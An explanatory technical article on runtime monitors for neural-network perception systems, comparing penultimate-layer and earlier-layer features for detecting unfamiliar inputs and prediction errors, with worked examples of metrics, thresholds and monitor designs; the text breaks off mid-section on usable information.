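# Penultimate-layer and multi-layer features for runtime monitoring of neural networks

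## What does a runtime monitor read inside a neural network?

A runtime monitor checks a trained neural network while the network is in use. For each input, it either accepts the network's output or raises an alarm, and the surrounding system can then brake, hand control to a person or discard the output. Engineers build such monitors mainly for machines that depend on cameras or laser scanners, such as automated cars, drones and aircraft with vision-based landing systems. The correct output is not available during operation, so a monitor has to infer errors from indirect signs, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*.

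Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, sort monitors that stand outside the network by whether they read its input, its internal values or its output. The output is convenient to read because a classifier already attaches a probability to each answer, but that probability can be badly wrong on strange inputs. When Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network that recognises handwritten digits, it assigned around 4,000 of them to some digit with a probability above 0.95. Results like this are one reason to read the internal values.

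### One image through a classifier

A small network might receive a colour photograph of a dog, 32 pixels on each side, and sort it into one of ten classes. The picture enters as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer slides a set of small filters across these grids. At every position, each filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers beneath it, and the layer then replaces negative results with zero, a step called ReLU. The result is an activation, the value that a neuron or channel computes for a given input. The activations of one filter form a grid, or channel, and the stack of all channels is the layer's feature map. Papers give its size as C × H × W, for channels, height and width.

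Suppose the first layer has 64 filters and keeps the full 32 × 32 resolution. Its feature map holds 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 activations. Each later layer takes the previous feature map as input and usually produces one with more channels and a coarser grid, so the last one might measure 256 × 8 × 8. Many networks then apply global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its mean over all positions, leaving 256 numbers in this example.

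Pooling each channel to its mean takes little computation but discards location. A channel with the four values 0, 0, 0 and 12 has a mean of 3, and so does a channel with 3 in every position. The mean therefore can't distinguish one strong response in a corner from a weak response everywhere, which matters if the strong response came from a small, distant pedestrian. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), which monitors a detector that works from laser scans, instead keeps five statistics per channel: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles. In the example, the maximum would distinguish the two channels.

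The final layer turns the 256 pooled numbers into ten class scores, or logits, each a weighted sum with its own weights. A softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. For example, three scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The penultimate layer is the last hidden layer before the class scores, and in this network its output is the vector of 256 numbers. A monitor at that point receives one such vector per picture and reduces it to a single score for how suspicious the picture is. A monitor can do the same at an earlier layer, but the designer must first decide how to shrink a much larger feature map.

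### Why "last layer" is ambiguous in a detector

A classifier gives one answer per image, while an object detector has to find an unknown number of objects, draw a box around each and label it. The detector's backbone extracts feature maps at several resolutions, its neck merges them across scales, and its head outputs boxes and classes. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman argue in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* that researchers should study monitors separately for each task because the architectures differ so much. Some detectors, for example, have a stage that proposes candidate regions, which a plain classifier lacks.

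No part of an object detector corresponds exactly to a classifier's penultimate layer, and papers use "last layer" for different places. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026), which monitors detectors on driving images, uses the term for the final stage of the backbone. In its ResNet-50, a common image network with four stages, the final stage has 2,048 channels and the first has 256. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which monitors a runway detector, uses the term for the layer just before the output, where the network computes class scores for each box.

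Keser and Knoll's monitor reads what is best called the last backbone layer. After pooling, this layer yields one vector per image, regardless of what the detector finds. The per-box scores yield one vector per detection, so they give a monitor nothing for a runway that the detector misses.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Monitors most often look for unfamiliar inputs. In-distribution inputs resemble the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ from it in a way that matters for the task. Under semantic shift, the content of the image changes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, gives the example of an apple shown to a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs whose ten classes include airplanes, birds and trucks but no fruit. Covariate shift changes how the same content appears. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance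 of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relation of labels to inputs, p(y|x), stays the same. Its example is a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

Researchers don't all use these terms in the same way. Ferreira and colleagues call a new class "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for known objects with unusual attributes, such as pedestrians in winter clothes when the training pictures were taken in summer. Researchers also disagree about whether covariate shift counts as OOD. The benchmark in *DisCoPatch* (2025) includes corrupted pictures of known classes as OOD cases. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution, because a good classifier should still recognise the dog. The choice of convention therefore determines whether flagging every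 blurry dog helps or hurts a monitor's score.

Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes more closely than far-OOD inputs do. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other kinds of object, as near and handwritten digits as far. They found it hard to separate the two groups by meaning for ImageNet's thousand classes, so they grouped the test sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them, and "near" on ImageNet therefore partly means hard for current methods.

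### Wrong predictions

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong goal for a monitor meant to discard errors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct. The ideal monitor raises an alarm for every input outside that scope and no others. This scope differs from the set of familiar inputs. A network may well classify an unfamiliar input, such as a brightened picture, correctly, and an alarm would then discard a correct answer. The network also misclassifies some pictures that closely resemble its training data, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss all of those errors.

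Guérin and colleagues used the known labels to simulate a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector and measured what share of a network's errors it would reject. They did this for two network designs and 27 OOD test sets. The median share was below 93% when the unfamiliar pictures belonged to new classes, and lower still for covariate shift and for adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to a picture that make the network fail.

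The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector catches depends on the mix of test pictures. Suppose there are 1,000 familiar pictures, of which the network gets 80 wrong, and 1,000 pictures of new classes, all of which it must get wrong. The detector catches 1,000 of the 1,080 errors, or 92.6%. With only 10 pictures of new classes, it catches 10 of 90 errors, or 11.1%. The detector would therefore catch a much smaller share of errors in a deployment where new classes are rare than on the benchmark.

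Which monitor looked best also depended on what it was meant to detect. Of the six that Guérin and colleagues compared, one that records the range of each activation on training data caught the largest share of errors but was not the best at spotting OOD inputs.

Dario and colleagues go further and argue that every monitor of activations should be tested on errors, since an odd activation may come from an odd input or from the network's misreading of an ordinary one. Their runway experiment illustrates the drawbacks of targeting odd inputs and of targeting errors. Under heavy artificial fog, the detector was wrong on 29% of images. A monitor of simple image properties, such as brightness and the amount of edges, rejected nearly all of those images, but also 94% of the images that the detector had handled correctly. A monitor of the per-box class scores has the better target and rejected only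 13% of the correctly handled images, but it caught just 27% of the errors, so it would still be a poor safeguard in fog.

The best layer may also depend on the target. Ferreira and colleagues describe early layers as holding the raw detail of the data and later layers as holding its interpretation, and they report no agreed rule for choosing between them. If this description is right, an early layer could be useful for detecting fog but misleading when the network still performs well in it. Guérin and colleagues did not test this, because both of their activation monitors used the last layer before classification.

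### Missed objects

Cheng and colleagues list four kinds of error an object detector can make: missed objects, ghost objects, wrong classes and boxes of the wrong size. Much of the work on driving focuses on missed objects, because the planner gets no signal that anything is missing. A missed-object monitor predicts whether the detector has overlooked something in the current frame, which many papers call introspection.

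To train and test such a monitor, researchers run the detector on annotated frames and label each frame good or bad. Keser and Knoll label a frame bad if any annotated object lacks a predicted box of the same class with an intersection-over-union of at least 0.5, meaning that the area the two boxes share is at least half the area they cover together. Yatbaz and colleagues use a similar rule for laser scans, but require only that the centres lie within 3 metres of each other, and count only road users in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car. Under that rule, 918 of their 6,019 test frames were bad. Dario and colleagues require an overlap of 0.7 and also label an image bad if the detector reports an object that isn't there. Results under these different rules are not directly comparable. All three rules also give the same label to a frame with one of twenty objects missed and a frame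 with all twenty missed.

### Measuring a monitor on ten frames

Imagine a monitor that has scored ten frames, where a higher score means more suspicious. Afterwards somebody checks which frames were bad.

| Score | 90 | 85 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | bad | good | bad | bad | good | good | bad | good | good | good |

AUROC is the probability that a random bad frame has a higher score than a random good one. Four bad and six good frames make 24 pairs. The bad frame that scores 90 outranks all six good ones, those at 80 and 60 outrank five each, and the one at 30 outranks three. The bad frame therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. Random scores would give about 0.5. The calculation doesn't use a threshold.

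FPR95 is the false positive rate at a threshold that catches at least 95% of the positive class, which here is the bad frames. There are only four bad frames, so the threshold must catch all of them, and the alarm has to sound at scores of 30 and above. Three of the six good frames also score 30 or above, so FPR95 is 50%.

The missed-error rate describes a monitor at the threshold its designer has chosen. If the alarm sounds for scores above 55, the monitor misses one of the four bad frames, the one scoring 30, so the rate is 25%. Keser and Knoll report this quantity as the false negative rate. The "residual hazard" of Dario and colleagues is similar but divides by all the frames rather than only the bad ones, and here it would be 10%.

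Authors disagree on which class is positive. *OpenOOD* (2022) defines AUROC with in-distribution inputs as the positive class, and Zhang and colleagues reversed this in the next version of the benchmark. Swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged but changes FPR95. With good frames as the positive class, the monitor must accept all six, which score up to 85. It also accepts three of the four bad frames, so FPR95 becomes 75%.

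A monitor can have a tolerable AUROC and still have a very high false-alarm rate. The best version of Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor reached an AUROC of 0.704, but at the threshold that caught 95% of bad frames, it also raised an alarm on 76% of good ones. The detector's highest confidence score did worse than chance as a monitor, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this happened because bad frames tend to contain more objects, so at least one object is likely to get a high score.

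### From a score to an alarm

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 tells an engineer where to put the threshold before any bad frames have turned up. For that, the usual tool is a calibration set, a collection of normal inputs that played no part in training. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse a simple way to use one. For suspicion scores, where high is bad, count the calibration inputs that score at least as high as the new input. Call this number k, and the size of the set n. The p-value is

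p = (1 + k) / (n + 1).

With 100 calibration inputs, if three score at least as high as the new input, then p = 4/101, or about 0.04. An engineer who accepts false alarms on 5% of normal inputs would set the alarm to sound when p is at most 0.05, which means that at most four calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one. The threshold is therefore the fifth-highest calibration score, and any score above it triggers the alarm. The smallest p-value that 100 calibration inputs can produce is 1/101, so a false-alarm rate of one in 200 requires at least 199 calibration inputs.

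The 5% holds only on average over possible calibration sets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) applies this result to OOD detection and stresses that a team has only one calibration set. The true false-alarm rate for that set follows a known distribution, in this example Beta(5, 96). About nine sets in ten give a rate between 2% and 9%, and a team cannot tell from its set whether its rate is unusually high. With 10,000 calibration inputs, the typical deviation shrinks to about 0.2 percentage points. The calculation covers one score from one monitor, and separate alarms at several layers would add false alarms.

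The guarantee also assumes that new normal inputs come from the same source as the calibration set, and it does not cover how many bad inputs the monitor will catch. Which inputs count as normal again depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. For a monitor of errors, Guérin and colleagues recommend leaving out images that the network gets wrong. When they did so while fitting a monitor based on activation ranges, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. They expected this to help in choosing thresholds too, but did not test it.

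## Why do most monitors read only the penultimate layer?

An engineer can compute a suspicion score and set a threshold at any layer, but most published monitors for classifiers use the penultimate one. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) write in *Prototype Fusion* that existing methods for OOD detection rely mostly on this layer and assume that it holds the most informative representation of familiar inputs. Some reasons for using it concern what the layer contains, but others, such as its small size and its use in earlier papers, are not evidence that it is the best layer to monitor.

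### Inputs of one class should look alike

Two photographs of dogs can differ in nearly every pixel. As a network processes them, its layers should gradually discard differences in pose and background and keep the information the final layer needs to classify both as dogs. By the penultimate layer, the feature vectors of the two photographs should be similar to each other and different from the vector of a truck.

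*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) assumes that layers close to the output hold high-level information, and that their values are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes (Assumption 1). If so, a monitor can store a compact description of each class's normal values and raise an alarm when an input does not fit the description of the predicted class. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) had already chosen layers near the output for similar reasons. More recently, *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) uses penultimate features for one half of its monitor because they represent the image at "the highest level of abstraction".

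The assumption is plausible because training favors it. The final layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries, so the layers before it have to produce features that such boundaries can separate. But the assumption covers only inputs that belong to a known class. If a network trained on horses and trucks is shown a zebra, the process that removes a horse's background may also remove the zebra's stripes. Only a detection experiment can show whether a monitor could still tell the zebra from a horse.

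### Recording the normal values of each neuron

In their 2018 monitor, Cheng and colleagues reduce each neuron to one bit, 1 if its activation is above zero and 0 otherwise, so a layer of 40 neurons gives a 40-bit pattern. After training, they run the training images through the network again and store, for each class, the patterns of the correctly classified images. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if a new input's pattern isn't in the set stored for the predicted class.

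A harmless new image can easily produce a pattern that no training image produced. The monitor therefore also accepts patterns within a small Hamming distance of a stored one, which differ from it in only a few bits. If the set contains just 001, a margin of one bit adds 101, 011 and 000. These sets can become very large, so the monitor stores them as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that check one bit at a time and merge branches that lead to the same result. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron.

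With a larger margin, the monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.19% of validation images. With no margin, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, and 10.7% of those were misclassified. With a margin of two bits, it flagged only 0.6%, and 31.7% of those were misclassified. Calculated from these figures, the share of the network's errors that the monitor caught fell from about 69% to about 16%.

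Henzinger and colleagues use a box abstraction, which records each neuron's lowest and highest values, instead of bits, over the correctly classified training images of a class. In their worked example, the monitored layer has two neurons, and five training inputs of one class give the vectors (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The first neuron ranges from 0 to 0.04 and the second from 0.27 to 0.39, so the box is [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39].

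Suppose the network assigns a new input to this class and the layer outputs (0.03, 0.35). Both values lie within their ranges, so the monitor accepts the prediction. If the layer outputs (0.03, 0.45), the monitor rejects the prediction because the second value is above 0.39. The monitor always uses the box of the predicted class. The other class in the example has the box [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51], which contains the vector (0.40, 0.48), but the monitor would still raise an alarm for that vector if the network had predicted the first class.

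A single box covers too much space when a class's vectors form separate groups. If all nine training vectors in the example belonged to one class, their box would be [0, 0.52] × [0.27, 0.51] and would accept (0.20, 0.35), which lies in the gap between the groups. Henzinger and colleagues therefore split each class's vectors into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every vector to the nearest of k centres, and then draw a box around each cluster. They increase k until another cluster brings little improvement. The monitor accepts an input if its vector falls into any box of the predicted class.

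A box stores only two numbers per neuron and accepts every vector used to build it, but a new image from the same road can produce a vector just outside it. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) reports that even slight changes, such as in daylight, could cause false alarms on a laboratory race track, and considers even a 1% false alarm rate unacceptable for automated driving. Cheng calculates how far each monitored neuron could move if every input value shifted by up to a chosen amount Δ, and widens the box to match. An image within Δ of a training image then cannot raise an alarm. In the track test, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before.

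In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2021) replace the extremes with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each neuron and class. The monitor checks whether each neuron's activation lies between μ − 2σ and μ + 2σ, which would cover about 95% of values under a Gaussian distribution, and raises an alarm if too few neurons are in range. It has to tolerate some neurons out of range because, in a layer of 40, a normal input has two on average, and if the neurons varied independently, only 13% of normal inputs would have none. At similar false-alarm rates, this monitor mostly matched or beat the boxes on four image datasets, with a clear gain on CIFAR-10. Researchers have since applied it to object detectors.

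However, activations need not follow a Gaussian distribution. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues recommends Chebyshev's inequality as a more cautious basis for such intervals because it holds for any distribution. It guarantees only that at least 89% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, compared with 99.7% under a Gaussian.

### Measuring distance between whole vectors

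Boxes and Gaussian intervals check each neuron separately, so they can miss an odd combination of individually normal values. The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean μ_c of the penultimate vectors f(x) for each class c. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The confidence score is

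M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

or minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean. A low score is suspicious.

Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The vectors (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) both pass a test that allows each neuron to be up to two standard deviations from its mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2.4 and 45. The second distance is much larger because the neurons usually rise and fall together, but in that vector one is high and the other is low.

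Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for applying this score to the penultimate layer. The network's score for class c is linear in the penultimate features: w_cᵀf + b_c. Now suppose that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the shared covariance Σ, and that all classes are equally common. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of f under class c is

−½(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c) = μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ f − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c − ½ fᵀ Σ⁻¹ f.

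The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is linear in f, with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c. Gaussian classes would therefore lead to the same kind of classifier that the network applies to the penultimate layer but not to earlier layers.

A linear classifier can also work on features that are far from Gaussian, so its accuracy doesn't show that the features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might" have this shape. To support this, they classified test images by the nearest class mean under the Mahalanobis distance and matched the accuracy of the softmax classifier. But classification cannot test the term that cancels when classes are compared, and that term is part of the monitor's score. It affects how far an input lies from all the classes at once, which matters for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Sun, Ming and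 colleagues (2022) tested the shape directly in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that the features of each class failed a standard test of normality.

The score can still be useful when its assumptions fail. Lee and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs of house numbers, with each score's threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The penultimate-layer score rejected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the highest softmax probability. This supports reading the penultimate layer instead of the output, but the comparison didn't include earlier layers.

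Sun and colleagues avoid any assumption about shape. They first scale each penultimate vector to length 1, z = f/‖f‖, and store the scaled vectors of the training images. For a new vector z*, they sort the stored vectors by distance and take the distance to the k-th nearest,

r_k = ‖z* − z₍ₖ₎‖.

The monitor raises an alarm if r_k is above a threshold. The CIFAR-10 version uses vectors of 512 numbers and k = 50, and the ImageNet version uses vectors of 2,048 numbers and k = 1,000. The scaling is essential because familiar images tend to produce longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, so the raw distances between familiar images can be large. In the ImageNet test, scaling cut the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor accepted by 61 percentage points.

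Sun and colleagues also compared this nearest-neighbour score with a Mahalanobis score on the same ImageNet network. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the nearest-neighbour monitor wrongly accepted 38.5% of unfamiliar ones and the Mahalanobis monitor 63.2%. Changing the scoring formula can therefore greatly change the error rate on the same network, so a fair test of layers has to keep the formula fixed.

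### Neural collapse

A stronger argument for the penultimate layer comes from what happens late in training. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks that already classified almost all their training images correctly. At that stage the loss, the quantity that training minimises, is still above zero, so the weights keep changing. Across three families of networks and seven image datasets, they observed the same pattern in the penultimate features and named it neural collapse.

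The vectors of each class shrink towards their mean, so the covariance within classes approaches zero. The class means spread out evenly. They approach equal distances from the mean of all the data, and the cosine of the angle between any two, measured from that mean, approaches −1/(C − 1) for C classes. With three classes, they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart, and with ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees. The weight vectors of the final classifier line up with these class means. Eventually, the network in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean.

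For a monitor, this looks ideal. Each known class would occupy little more than a point, and nearly all the remaining space would be free for unfamiliar inputs. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, turn the idea into a detector. They reason that training pushes familiar inputs towards the weight vector of their class, while nothing pushes unfamiliar inputs there. If h is the penultimate vector, μ_G the mean over all training images and w_c the weight vector of the predicted class, their score is

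cos(w_c, h − μ_G) · ‖w_c‖ + α‖h‖₁.

The cosine measures how well the input lines up with its predicted class. The last term, the sum of the absolute feature values times a constant α, makes the detector more likely to flag inputs with short feature vectors. Liu and Qin added it because the classes cluster less clearly on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The detector doesn't need full collapse to work. After only 50 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.944 on house numbers, compared with 0.913 for softmax confidence.

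Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images, but a monitor runs on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse on test images. It also describes settings in which stronger collapse on training data was associated with worse results on test data. A monitor designed for classes whose features collapse to a single point would then raise alarms on ordinary new images.

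Researchers also disagree about whether collapse helps to detect unfamiliar inputs, and even about what one study, by Haas and colleagues, found. *NECO* (2023) says the study found that collapsed models detect unfamiliar inputs better. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) says it found that nearly collapsed features make these inputs harder to separate, and that scaling vectors to unit length partly corrects this. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) says the same scaling causes early collapse and improves detection.

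The experimental results are also mixed. *Don't Collapse Your Features* added a training term that pulls each vector towards its class mean, and detection got worse. Sun and colleagues used supervised contrastive learning, a training method that draws images of the same class together. Their nearest-neighbour monitor for CIFAR-10 then wrongly accepted 11.1% of unfamiliar images, down from 29.2% with ordinary training. These results are compatible if the contrastive method helps for some reason other than tighter clusters. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) suggests that collapse may do harm by squeezing the features into the few directions that separate the known classes, so that the monitor cannot detect simple geometric differences.

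Neural collapse is a good explanation of why familiar inputs form clusters in the penultimate layer. It doesn't establish that unfamiliar inputs fall outside those clusters, or that they are easier to distinguish in that layer than in earlier ones.

### Testing later layers against earlier ones

Hashemi and colleagues compared layers directly. They trained a small network on some of the MNIST digits, treated the remaining digits as unfamiliar, and applied their Gaussian monitor separately to each of the four fully connected hidden layers.

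| Layer | Neurons | Unfamiliar digits detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 320 | 44.6% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 160 | 69.2% | 5.3% |
| 7 | 80 | 73.0% | 5.4% |
| 8 (penultimate) | 40 | 73.5% | 6.4% |

Layer 5 is clearly the worst, with the fewest detections and the most false alarms. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that later layers carry more meaningful features, and the results support this up to layer 7. It is much less clear that the penultimate layer improves on layer 7. The penultimate layer detected half a percentage point more of the unfamiliar digits, but its false-alarm rate was one point higher. With a slightly looser threshold, layer 7 might well have detected as many. The false-alarm rates are also hard to interpret, because Hashemi and colleagues define them as a share of all flagged inputs but equate them with the type-1 error, which is a share of normal inputs.

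This is evidence for late layers, but it comes from one small network and the easiest of the common image datasets, and it does not cover the convolutional layers. New digits also favour late layers, because they differ from the known digits in content, which late layers should represent best. In tests with boxes on MNIST, Henzinger and colleagues likewise found the last hidden layer sufficient when the network had learned most of the digits, but not when it had learned only a few.

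Evidence against reading only the penultimate layer was available from the start. Lee and colleagues computed their Mahalanobis score at several depths of a CIFAR-10 network and found that earlier features often did better than the final ones. They saw this with two collections of unfamiliar photographs and one type of adversarial attack.

### The layer is small

Layer size determined which layers the first on-off monitors could read. Binary decision diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 variables, according to Cheng and colleagues, whose monitored layers had 40 and 84 neurons. Even the 84-neuron layer was hard to monitor. For German traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues monitored only a quarter of its neurons and built the monitor for a single class, the stop sign. When Henzinger and colleagues tried to build an on-off monitor for all 84 neurons, they ran out of memory on a laptop with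 8 gigabytes.

The penultimate layer also makes it easy to choose which neurons to keep. Cheng and colleagues keep the neurons that most influence the monitored class's score, measured by the derivative of that score with respect to each neuron's output. In the penultimate layer, this derivative is the weight that connects the neuron to the class score, so it doesn't need to be calculated.

A covariance matrix has a similar problem with large layers, because its size grows with the square of the number of features. It has 65,536 entries for a penultimate vector of 256 numbers, but would have about 4.3 billion for a first layer with 65,536 activations.

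These reasons are about convenience, and they are much weaker than they used to be. The size of a box grows only linearly with the number of neurons. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a later on-off monitor that stores its patterns as plain arrays on a graphics processor instead of in decision diagrams, and also covers convolutional layers. Global average pooling can even make earlier layers more convenient, because they often have fewer channels, as in a ResNet-50, and so pool to shorter vectors.

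### Later papers inherited the choice

Once early monitors used the penultimate layer, later ones could adopt it without testing the alternatives. Sun and colleagues write that they "follow the convention" of SSD+, an earlier method based on the Mahalanobis distance. They compared the penultimate layer only with the projection head, an extra output of 128 numbers added after it for contrastive training. The penultimate layer performed better on every test set, and they suggest this is probably because it preserves more information than the much smaller head. By that reasoning, an earlier layer might preserve even more, but they did not test one.

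Work on runtime monitoring for safety-critical systems has also reused earlier methods. Dario and colleagues took the training procedure for their runway monitor from earlier work on boxes and applied it to the class scores of each detection. According to the 2023 tutorial, the methods it covers are largely generic and come with no guidance on which layer to monitor.

Reading only the penultimate layer is still common in 2026. *MahaVar* (2026) builds a new score from the Mahalanobis distances to the different classes and bases it on neural collapse in the penultimate layer. *MM++* (2026) notes that Mahalanobis++, a recent refinement that scales vectors to unit length before measuring distances, is still restricted to that layer. *Catalyst* (2026) challenges the "conventional paradigm" of using only the pooled penultimate vector, but the information it adds comes from the same layer before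 pooling. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) likewise describes the usual methods as using the output, the penultimate layer or both. Papers that propose an alternative have a reason to exaggerate how dominant the old approach is, but new methods such as *MahaVar* support their description.

The habit of reading only the penultimate layer also affects how researchers test multi-layer monitors. Gul and colleagues list nine established methods as baselines for their own, most of which use class scores or penultimate features. A multi-layer monitor can beat all such baselines and still do no better than a monitor that reads a single, well-chosen earlier layer.

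## What can earlier layers show that the penultimate layer has lost?

Reading earlier layers can help a monitor because a layer can discard a difference between familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and no later layer can restore it. Each layer applies a fixed function to the output of the layer before it, so two pictures that produce identical activations at one layer also do so at every later layer. But two pictures that produce different activations at an early layer can produce identical ones further on.

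Information theory calls this the data processing inequality. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For any function t, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) state in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

For a monitor, let U record whether the input x is unfamiliar, and let h₁ and h₂ be the complete outputs of the first two layers. Then

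I(U; x) ≥ I(U; h₁) ≥ I(U; h₂),

and so on up to the class scores. In a ResNet, whose blocks add their input to their output, the chain runs from one block to the next.

### A toy network that discards texture

A few numbers make the earlier example of horses, trucks and a zebra concrete. The network's first layer outputs a shape value s and a texture value t, which measures stripes. Horses in the training set have s between 0.8 and 1.0, and trucks have s between 0 and 0.2. Both have t between 0 and 0.2, so stripes don't help to separate the classes. The second layer has a single neuron, which ignores them:

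h = 1 · s + 0 · t.

Now the network receives a zebra with s = 0.95 and t = 0.9. A box monitor at the first layer rejects it because the texture value is far above 0.2. At the second layer, h = 0.95 is inside the horses' range of 0.8 to 1.0, so a box monitor there accepts it. A Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score wouldn't help, since an ordinary horse with s = 0.95 gives the same h. If half the test pictures are horses, half are zebras, and both have the same distribution of s, the first layer holds one bit of information about which animal is shown and the second layer holds none.

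Abnormal shapes are different. An animal with s = 0.5 would fall outside both classes' ranges at both layers.

### Does training really discard this information?

*Beyond the Class Subspace* explains why a network might learn a weight near zero for texture. If a feature doesn't vary with the class, the usual training loss provides no gradient to preserve it, while regularisation discourages the network from spending capacity on it. In an earlier paper from the same group, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove an idealised version. They consider training images that all come from one domain, such as microscope images of colon tissue. Domain features x_d distinguish these images from other kinds but are independent of the features that separate the classes. Suppose training finds a representation z that keeps everything needed for the label y and minimises

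I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where β sets how much predicting the label matters relative to compression. Any information about x_d would increase the first term without improving the second, so the best representation has I(x_d; z) = 0.

Real training need not reach this ideal. For a ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 53.0% on eight image sets from other domains, and 38.2% on handwritten digits alone. A Mahalanobis score on the same network reduced the average to 12.5%, so much of the domain information had evidently survived and softmax confidence made poor use of it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure the mutual information directly. They address the problem by adding a second network pretrained on more varied images, so their experiments don't show how well the colon network's own earlier layers would have worked.

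How much information the penultimate layer loses also depends on the training data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* measured the effective number of directions in which features vary. This was close to the number of classes for six of eight datasets, but about 62 times the number of classes for photographs of rocks. Images within each rock class vary so much that the network can't compress them to a few directions without hurting classification.

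Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested a similar setup to the toy network. They generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained networks to classify one of the three. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on a layer's activations to recover the features that the task didn't need. In AlexNet, an older convolutional network, training partly suppressed these features. They became harder to recover in later layers, and were harder to recover than in an untrained copy, but accuracy stayed above chance.

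Recovery also got worse with depth in the untrained AlexNet, so part of the decline comes from the architecture rather than training. These results show how easily a linear classifier can read the features, not how much information remains, because a more complex classifier could find information that a linear one misses.

Partial suppression can still cause a monitor to fail. If the toy network's second layer computed s + 0.05t, the zebra would score 0.995. Horses could score from 0.8 to 1.01, so a box monitor would accept the zebra.

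### Information can be present but hard to read

Taken alone, the data processing inequality would favour the raw pixels over every layer, since they contain everything the network receives. Xu and colleagues explain why this conclusion is wrong in practice. An encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text, but a reader without the computing power to break the code can't use it. They therefore define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

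I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

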